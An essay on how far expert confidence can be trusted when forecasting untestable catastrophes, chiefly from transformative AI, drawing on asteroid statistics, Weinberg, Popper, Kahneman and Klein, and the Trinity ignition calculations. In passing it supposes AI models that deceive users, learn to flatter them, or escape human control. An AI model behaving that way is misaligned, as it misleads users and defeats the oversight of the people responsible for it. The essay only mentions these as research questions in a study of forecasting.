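# Expert confidence and scientific method under deep uncertainty about transformative technology

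## What the question is and what makes it hard to test

Expert judgement under deep uncertainty means using specialists' opinions, often stated as probabilities, on questions that people must act on before any experiment or record can settle them. A prominent example is the long-term effect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear engineers and radiation biologists faced other such questions half a century ago. The value of an expert's opinion depends on the grounds for it. Lists of threats to humanity often include both an asteroid impact and a catastrophe caused by AI, but the grounds for estimating their probabilities have little in common.

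### Asteroids and AI

Astronomers estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from the orbits and number of asteroids. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) generated five million simulated asteroids from a model of the near-Earth population and followed each for 150 years. Three struck the Earth in those 750 million object-years, a rate of 4 in a billion per object per year. With an estimated 22,800 real objects larger than about 140 metres, the yearly chance of an impact is about 9 in 100,000, or one impact in some 11,000 years. The team allowed for the uncertainty of so few hits, since two would have given 6 in 100,000 and four would have given 12 in 100,000. Earlier estimates, dating back to 1941, range from 1 to 50 in 100,000.

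A second way to estimate the rate of large impacts is to extrapolate from small ones, which happen often enough to count. US government sensors recorded more than 600 bright fireballs in 25 years, according to *The frequency of window damage caused by bolide airbursts* (2018), and the sizes of the objects follow a power law. If R₀ is the yearly rate of impacts by objects wider than D₀, the rate for objects wider than D is R₀ × (D/D₀)^−b. For fireballs, b is about 2.7, so objects ten times as wide arrive about 500 times less often. In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, Cheng and Scolnic (2026) estimate from one fireball record that objects over 10 metres wide arrive at a rate of 0.22 a year. Extrapolating to 140 metres, well beyond the sizes at which anyone fitted that slope, gives about 18 in 100,000 a year, twice the figure from the simulated orbits.

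That agreement calls for caution, because the two methods give different rates for 10-metre objects. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (Chow and Brown, 2025) reports that fireballs imply an impact every two to three years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40. Chow and Brown checked one proposed cause, the recent break-up of a larger body near the Earth, against 14 impacts from the past 30 years and found no evidence for it. The gap remains unexplained. Experts can therefore disagree tenfold even about a purely physical rate, but they can count the impacts and they know which observations would narrow the gap.

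For AI, there is neither a count of past catastrophes nor an accepted theory for predicting them. There are no earlier cases in which people built machines more capable than themselves and either kept or lost control of them. Small AI failures could be counted, but no known law relates their frequency to that of catastrophes, the way the power law relates the frequency of fireballs to that of large asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same contrast with asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which argues that governments should not act on such probability estimates. The estimates also differ widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a worried group at 25%.

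### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have had words for this contrast for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as in insurance. An insurer can pool ten thousand houses and know fairly well what next year's fires will cost. Knight held that such measurable uncertainty is in effect not uncertainty at all. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which people do not know the distribution, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Forecasters now call such a group a reference class, meaning the set of past cases they use to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case.

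He also conceded that when a person faces a single case, it makes little difference to their conduct whether the odds are measurable, because they turn their opinion into a fraction and act on it anyway. This fraction is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects something, whether or not they have data. Anyone can therefore give a probability of an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about whether it deserves the trust they place in an insurer's probabilities.

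Risk analysts also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which a person has seen only three faces. Uncertainty about how the die will land is aleatory, while uncertainty about the hidden faces is epistemic, and turning the die over would remove it. Astronomers resolved a similar epistemic uncertainty about the asteroid 2024 YR4, which they had given a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032. NASA (2026) reported in March 2026 that two new observations with the Webb space telescope had ruled out the collision. The asteroid was on the same course as before, but astronomers now knew its orbit better. In Lohn's view, uncertainty about AI catastrophe is also mostly epistemic, but no comparable observation is available to remove it.

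Deep uncertainty is a broader notion than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the RAND research institute, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right model of how the main forces are related,
- the probabilities to put on the model's uncertain quantities,
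- how to value the possible outcomes.

Under this definition, disagreement is enough to make uncertainty deep, even if each party feels quite sure. Asteroid risk doesn't fit the definition well, because astronomers share a model of asteroid orbits and hardly anyone disputes that a large impact would be bad. People who argue about AI disagree about how very capable systems would behave, how likely different outcomes are, and how much benefit to give up for a given gain in safety. The RAND team's response was robust decision making, a search for actions that do tolerably well across many possible futures.

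The AI dispute is about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to or greater than that of the industrial revolution. A tail risk is the chance of an unlikely but extreme outcome. Many experts, though by no means all, consider a catastrophe from transformative AI to be a tail risk.

### How to grade a forecast

Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry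 an umbrella.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts once people know the outcome. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score lower. A 70% forecast of rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not.

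| Stated chance of rain | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Logarithmic, rain | Logarithmic, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance and says so can expect an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.25. The rules differ most in how they treat certainty. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens takes an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success can offset.

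Neither rule distinguishes well between forecasts of tail risks. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance of happening in the coming year, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0001 and their logarithmic scores by 0.01, although the first forecaster thought the catastrophe was ten thousand times more likely.

### Why a direct test is out of reach

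Measuring calibration requires many outcomes, which weather forecasters get by forecasting every day. Applying a scoring rule requires at least one. For the long-term question about AI, there will be no outcome until after people have made the decisions that the forecast was meant to inform. Even then there would be only one, because the first transition to transformative AI can happen only once. If one expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, either result is compatible with both forecasts, so we could learn very little from it about who judged better.

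The answer also depends on what people do. Lempert and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of the long term, since the people who live in that future will shape it by their decisions. With AI, the reactions of companies, governments and the public are part of the process that the expert is trying to predict. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. A probability of catastrophe is therefore ambiguous unless the expert says what behaviour it assumes. The chance if developers carry on as they are may be far higher than the chance given the precautions they will probably take. Two experts who say 5% and 40% may agree about the technology and differ only in how they expect people to respond.

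Finally, the worst outcomes would leave nobody to learn from them. Even for asteroids, researchers have almost no data to check their models of the global effects of a large impact against, so they rely on traces of ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests. Nugent and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Toon and others on the missing evidence: "it is to be hoped that no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur". For human extinction, there is no direct evidence at all, since every historical record that anyone can consult comes from a world in which it has not happened. A forecaster who gave it no chance would never incur the infinite penalty for being wrong, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

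### Weinberg's trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of this sort trans-scientific, meaning that they concern facts and can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them. His main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at the 60% level.

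The numbers are so large because the sample needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many animals. Weinberg considered raising the dose thirtyfold, which would cut the requirement to around 10 million mice, still an impractical number. Extrapolating from high doses isn't a safe alternative, because the result depends on the curve chosen. Some indirect evidence suggested to Weinberg that at low doses the effect rises with the square of the dose. If that curve is fitted to the same doubling at 30 roentgens, 150 millirems would add 0.0025%, 200 times less than the 0.5% a straight line gives. This is model uncertainty, the chance that the theory or calculation behind an estimate is wrong.

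Weinberg's second example is closer to the AI case. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. They did this by drawing up trees of possible failures and multiplying the known failure rates of the parts. Weinberg doubted such figures because no one could prove that the trees included every way a reactor might fail, and because checking them directly would mean running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

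Weinberg gave three reasons why science may be unable to answer a question: a test may be impossibly expensive, the subject may be too variable (he had human behaviour in mind), or the answer may depend on values. The mice illustrate only the first. All three apply to a forecast about transformative AI, which makes it a harder case than the one for which he coined the word.

Science can still answer part of a trans-scientific question. In Weinberg's example of reactor safety, scientists agree on what would happen if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped, but whether all the rods could ever fail together is trans-scientific. The AI question can be divided in a similar way. Researchers can find out in a laboratory whether a given model deceives its users in a given set-up, but not whether people decades from now will keep control of its successors. The boundary between scientific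 and trans-scientific questions can also move. By the time Weinberg wrote, engineers could build reactors that released a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original rules allowed, which brought exposures close to the level at which scientists could agree that there was no danger. He thought the scientist's main duty in such debates was to say where science ends, and he complained that neither side had been willing to do so in the quarrel over low-level radiation.

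People who must make decisions about AI before the question is settled therefore need to know how much to trust experts' confidence when nobody can check it, how much can be tested, and how to weigh what remains unknown.

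## Can expert judgement stand in for a test?

Scientists' confidence normally deserves trust because it rests on tests that other people can repeat. When an engineer says that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry, hardly anyone asks for the calculations, because her opinion draws on a great deal of testing, most of it done by others. Engineers have loaded steel beams until they broke, published the results and used them to build thousands of bridges.

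The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), gives two grounds for trusting scientists: they engage with the world over long periods, and they work as a community whose members criticise one another's claims before accepting them. Neither depends on individual brilliance. One of her cautionary cases is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's fertility. He reasoned from the conservation of energy that whatever energy a woman spent on study would be lost to her reproductive organs, and he cited a handful of patients as evidence. Clarke was an eminent doctor and the law of physics was sound, but nobody had tested his inference from that law to women's fertility.

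Researchers have tested many things about today's AI models. Their confidence in those results deserves ordinary trust, but their confidence about transformative AI needs other support. They can still eliminate bad reasoning by criticising one another's arguments. Without tests, however, competent experts can continue to defend different positions that are each internally consistent.

### Choosing between experts

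A layperson usually can't check an expert's reasoning, which is a bigger problem when two experts disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another without first becoming an expert. In his strict sense, experts have many true beliefs about their field and can use them to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only knows the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Many people are experts on the long-term effects of AI in the weak sense, but possibly nobody is in the strict sense.

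Goldman lists five things a novice could go by:

- the arguments that the rival experts offer,
- how many other experts agree with each,
- what third parties think of their competence, including their credentials,
- their interests and biases,
- their track records.

A novice who turns to experts on AI will find that they disagree. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI act as intended, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Klainerman, a distinguished mathematician, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

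Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can judge whether it is true. He suggests watching the debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression. Winning a debate about AI is weaker evidence of expertise than winning one about medicine, because even specialists can't check some of the crucial premises, such as whether a system far more capable than people would try to escape human control.

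Counting how many experts agree is useful only if they judge independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Suppose a novice starts with even odds on a claim, and each of two experts is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If both endorse it independently, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, but if one copies the other, they rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes how such copying could happen with catastrophe estimates. A prominent thinker offers 5% in a report, others have that figure in mind when asked for their own estimates, and 5% soon becomes the moderate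 position.

Credentials certify competence in a particular field. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman objected that Tsimerman had made the forecast with full confidence and the authority of the medal. The medal shows that Tsimerman can judge a proof, but it isn't evidence that he can forecast the progress of AI, and Klainerman's work on black holes doesn't qualify him to forecast it either.

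Every side has interests that could bias its claims. AI companies gain if investors believe that their products will be immensely powerful, safety researchers may like to think that they are saving humanity, and mathematicians have a profession to defend. But a novice who knows that someone has a motive to exaggerate still can't tell whether they have done so, or by how much.

The remaining option is to judge experts by their track records. Anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts can assess at first. For example, a novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can look up on the predicted day. Predictions about transformative AI can only be checked this way when it is too late for the result to be useful. Forecasters do have records on shorter-term questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these can't show whether forecasters tend to overestimate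 tail risks.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have also asked when experience makes an expert's hunches reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they reported that they mostly agreed, and settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what happens next, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

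Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A share trader doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political outcomes, like share prices, as effectively unpredictable. The conditions are also connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

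Parts of AI research are fairly regular. Developers can often estimate how much a model's error will fall if they train it with more data and computing power. Forecasters of transformative AI also have to predict what companies and governments will do for decades, which is the sort of political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein thought hopeless. And they have to assume that patterns seen in weaker systems will hold in much stronger ones. What people know about models' behaviour comes from models too weak to get round human control, and it may be a poor guide to models strong enough to do so.

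The condition about feedback is more clearly unmet. A researcher who changes a training method may find out within days whether it worked, but nobody has ever found out whether their forecast of a loss of control was right. The feedback that does exist could even mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. With AI, the error could run the other way, because a warning that led people to prevent a disaster could be mistaken for a false alarm.

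People who are skilled at one task are often less skilled at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable can be poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Similarly, an AI researcher may be an expert at training models but a beginner at judging how they will affect society in thirty years. The researcher may not notice the limits of their skill, because confidence often depends much more on how coherent a person's information is than on how good it is. A detailed story about AI can therefore produce unearned confidence, whether it ends with humanity destroyed or with everything turning out well.

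Still, the two conditions concern intuition. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without intuition because she can calculate it from a theory. Simple statistical formulas can also beat human judgement where regularities are weak, because they use weak cues consistently, but building one requires a measurable outcome and a set of similar cases. AI researchers who meet neither condition might still earn trust through explicit reasoning, if they have something to reason from, such as a theory or a set of similar cases.

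### Popper's case against prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that any method of reasoning could predict the long-run course of history. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was aimed at Marxists and others who claimed to have found history's laws. In its preface he argued as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
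3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Anyone who could state next century's discoveries in full today would already have made them in this century. Popper thought that calculating machines, too, could not scientifically predict their own future results.

This argument applies directly to forecasts of transformative AI, since the technology consists largely of knowledge that people don't yet have. But Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and he allowed conditional predictions. He contrasted prophecy, such as a forecast that a typhoon is coming, with an engineer's claim that a shelter must be built a certain way to withstand one. The claim that people will have lost control of AI by 2060 is a prophecy in this sense. Researchers can test the claim that a model will learn to flatter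 its users if developers reward it for pleasing them, which resembles the engineer's.

Popper's argument rules out predicting what people will discover, but not predicting that they will discover something, or roughly when. A drug company can't describe the medicines it will find next, but it can estimate from past projects how many candidates will survive clinical trials. Likewise, someone can expect AI to become much more capable without knowing how. Catastrophe is harder to predict this way, because the danger depends on details such as how the future systems work and which safety methods people invent. Popper's argument is therefore a stronger objection to confident forecasts of doom or safety than to forecasts of growing capability.

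Klainerman has a similar worry about machines. Present AI systems improve by optimising objectives that people supply, in small steps towards a better score. He asks what series of such steps could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and holds that those who predict runaway self-improvement must explain how optimisation would produce new concepts. This is a fair demand, but the lack of an explanation doesn't show that optimisation can't produce them. Klainerman also expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will supply the new ideas that major advances in AI require. Popper's argument applies to this prediction too, because it is about the growth of knowledge.

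### Three grounds for a probability

A forecaster might accept all this and offer only a probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against that more modest position. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they ask how a forecaster could justify a particular number to a sceptic. They find only three ways: past cases, theory and personal judgement.

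Past cases are a useful guide to a new one when they resemble it closely enough, and resemblance comes in degrees. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is tolerable. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no exact precedent, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

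Even abundant data may be too limited to estimate the risk of extinction. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which deaths followed a power law, and extrapolated the trend line to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data covered about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation added seven more. A very slight downward bend in the line would cut the answer by a factor of a thousand or more, and the slope had varied a good deal over the fifty years. AI has caused too few deaths for even this kind of extrapolation.

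A reliable theory can replace past cases as the basis for estimating a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for one jewel. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a machine of human ability needs as much computation as a human brain, and have then made further assumptions about how much computation the brain uses. If these assumptions are right, they provide some evidence about when such machines may arrive, but none about whether people could control them.

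Forecasters often make up for a missing theory by splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying the chances. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver assumed Donald Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and so gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump won the nomination, and the stages were probably not independent, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. The method is also very sensitive to its inputs. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6% overall, while six at 80% give 26%, and for an event like an AI catastrophe we cannot determine from data which figure to use.

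The remaining option is personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster may draw on cases or theory without being able to explain how, but they think there is too little of either to draw on here. They add that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that chance must always guess it.

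The probabilities people give for AI risks can depend heavily on how the question is asked, as in an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute that titotal reports. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the respondents can hardly have learned anything about AI between the surveys. They were not experts, whose estimates may be more stable.

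Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the release of AI models that anyone may download and modify would burden the people who use them, and a government owes those people a reason they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. Narayanan and Kapoor would still let governments use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on employment, where a good record is informative and the policies at stake are less burdensome. They also favour measures that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

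Someone can accept the argument's claims about probability and still reject its last step. Governments often act on judgement that they can't fully justify, for example when intelligence analysts warn that a hostile state may be about to attack. People who could die in a catastrophe also have a claim to a justification if the state decides to leave them exposed.

### Why rough numbers may still be useful

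Defenders of forecasting reply that the alternative to a rough number is usually a vague word. Two politicians can agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" while one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. Numbers also let others catch contradictions that words like "negligible" and "more worrying" would hide. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid. She also says that if such an attack happened, she would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. These three estimates are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the risk today is at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her stated figure.

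Forecasts can also show how opinion changes as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers published confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. That success only partly carries over to AI catastrophe, because the invasion showed who had been right, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have had no such test. Comparing a person's estimates can show that their views are inconsistent, but even perfectly consistent views may be far from the truth.

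A second reply comes from Bayesian decision theory, the view that a rational person acts as if they held probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost L. If the catastrophe has probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. If the catastrophe would cost 200 times as much as the precaution, the threshold is 0.5%. A minister who calls the probability unknowable and does nothing is acting as if it were below 0.5%.

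This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing to give a number avoids the issue, but it proves less than it may seem to. The minister's choice shows only which side of the threshold she is acting on, and only if she decides by expected cost. She might decline the precaution because she thinks it illegitimate to impose it based on such evidence, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's own position.

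The most serious objection to the essay is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is small. Yet the essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable. That is a forecast about a future with no reference class and no accepted theory. The essay also suggests that estimates run too high, partly because the field attracts people who already worry about AI, and a footnote sets aside reasons why they might be too low. Its defence is that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This may be a sound rule for a government, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. A policy that does some good if the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is high.

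Ignorance doesn't justify a middling probability either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the answer he meant as modest is a strong claim that the risk is about 700 times higher.

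### How much evidence is enough

Much of this quarrel is about the standard of proof. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid setting one. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

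Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and the two uses call for different standards of proof, but the same probability can inform both decisions. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted that figure as correct, and so has still had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough.

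Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's point to the choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Her main case was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling borderline slides cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, and calling them healthy makes a missed danger more likely, so the consequences of each error are relevant to the choice. A reported probability may depend on many such choices. Douglas later argued that scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. Neither the horror of extinction nor the cost of regulation is evidence about how likely extinction is.

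The choices Douglas described are unusually large in AI forecasting. Before giving a number, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, which past cases are relevant and how governments will respond, and each decision can change the number substantially. Jeffrey's division of labour, in which experts supply probabilities and politicians make decisions, works well for asteroids, but it is much harder to maintain when two experts' estimates can differ a hundredfold without either expert having made an obvious mistake.

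Inductive risk also explains why people who read the same evidence about AI disagree about what must be proved. Those who mainly fear needless restriction want the danger established before governments act, while those who mainly fear extinction want safety established before companies continue. When Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on those who would restrict AI, they are choosing which error to guard against, and no experiment could show whether that choice is right.

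Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

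## Past cases in which scientists judged an untested catastrophe

The only answer to Rudner's question is second-hand. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. By her account, Compton said he had approved the first test after calculating that the odds of setting the atmosphere on fire were slightly less than one in three million. Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of such a fire.

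Both figures, one in three million and zero, imply great confidence about something nobody had tried. Scientists have since judged other untested dangers, and many wrote down their reasons, so later readers can examine the basis for their confidence.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released might then heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to cross the country to consult Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe meanwhile calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He told John Horgan in 1991 that the possibility never crossed his mind at the first test, Trinity, in July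 1945. He was worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. Enrico Fermi relieved the tension by offering bets on whether the air would catch fire.

The evidence at the time was weaker than Bethe's certainty suggests. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that before Trinity nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that more experiments were needed, but the physicists went ahead on theory alone.

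Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself set out the full argument in a secret report for Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1946, a year after the test. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Fusing nuclei throw out fast particles, which heat the nuclei and electrons around them. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated the ratio of the rate of energy loss to the rate of energy gain at every temperature and called it the safety factor. A fire could spread only if this ratio fell below 1.

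Since they didn't know the true fusion rate, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to touch, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most dangerous reaction. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, by a very large factor at moderate temperatures and by a factor of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. They called this smaller margin disquieting, but argued that no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to anything like that temperature. If a far larger bomb did, hot electrons would also pass energy to light by colliding with it, which would drain the heat even faster.

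The report's conclusion is more guarded than Bethe's recollection. The physicists judged it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they left open a remote chance that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could still do worldwide harm through shock and radioactivity. In their last sentence, they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

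Bethe (1946), in a magazine article, called existing bombs "safe by enormous margins". This doesn't really conflict with what Konopinski and his colleagues wrote, because they asked whether air could burn at any temperature at all, while Bethe asked about the temperatures that a bomb produces. He put these at about a million degrees, because much of a bomb's weight is inert material that absorbs heat. The centre of the sun is about twenty times hotter, and even there the main reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. Bethe thought the extrapolation safe because it ran towards lower energies, where experiments had confirmed the theory, rather than towards higher ones, where new phenomena might appear. He conceded that the comparison with stars relies on inner temperatures that are themselves derived from theory. He also insisted that physicists repeat the analysis for every new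 type of bomb.

Scientists kept studying for decades whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure nitrogen fusion, without telling the experimenters what the data were for. Nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975), the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described a computer calculation that assumed a 375-megaton explosion and a fusion rate well above the measured one. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel called a runaway fire "completely impossible", and he could support that claim with measurements that scientists did not have in 1945.

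### Moonshine and lithium

Nuclear physicists have also been confidently wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He was partly justified, because physicists then fired protons at nuclei, and so few hit that the process used far more energy than it released. But his dismissal covered every method anyone might ever find. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and within weeks thought of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off more. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

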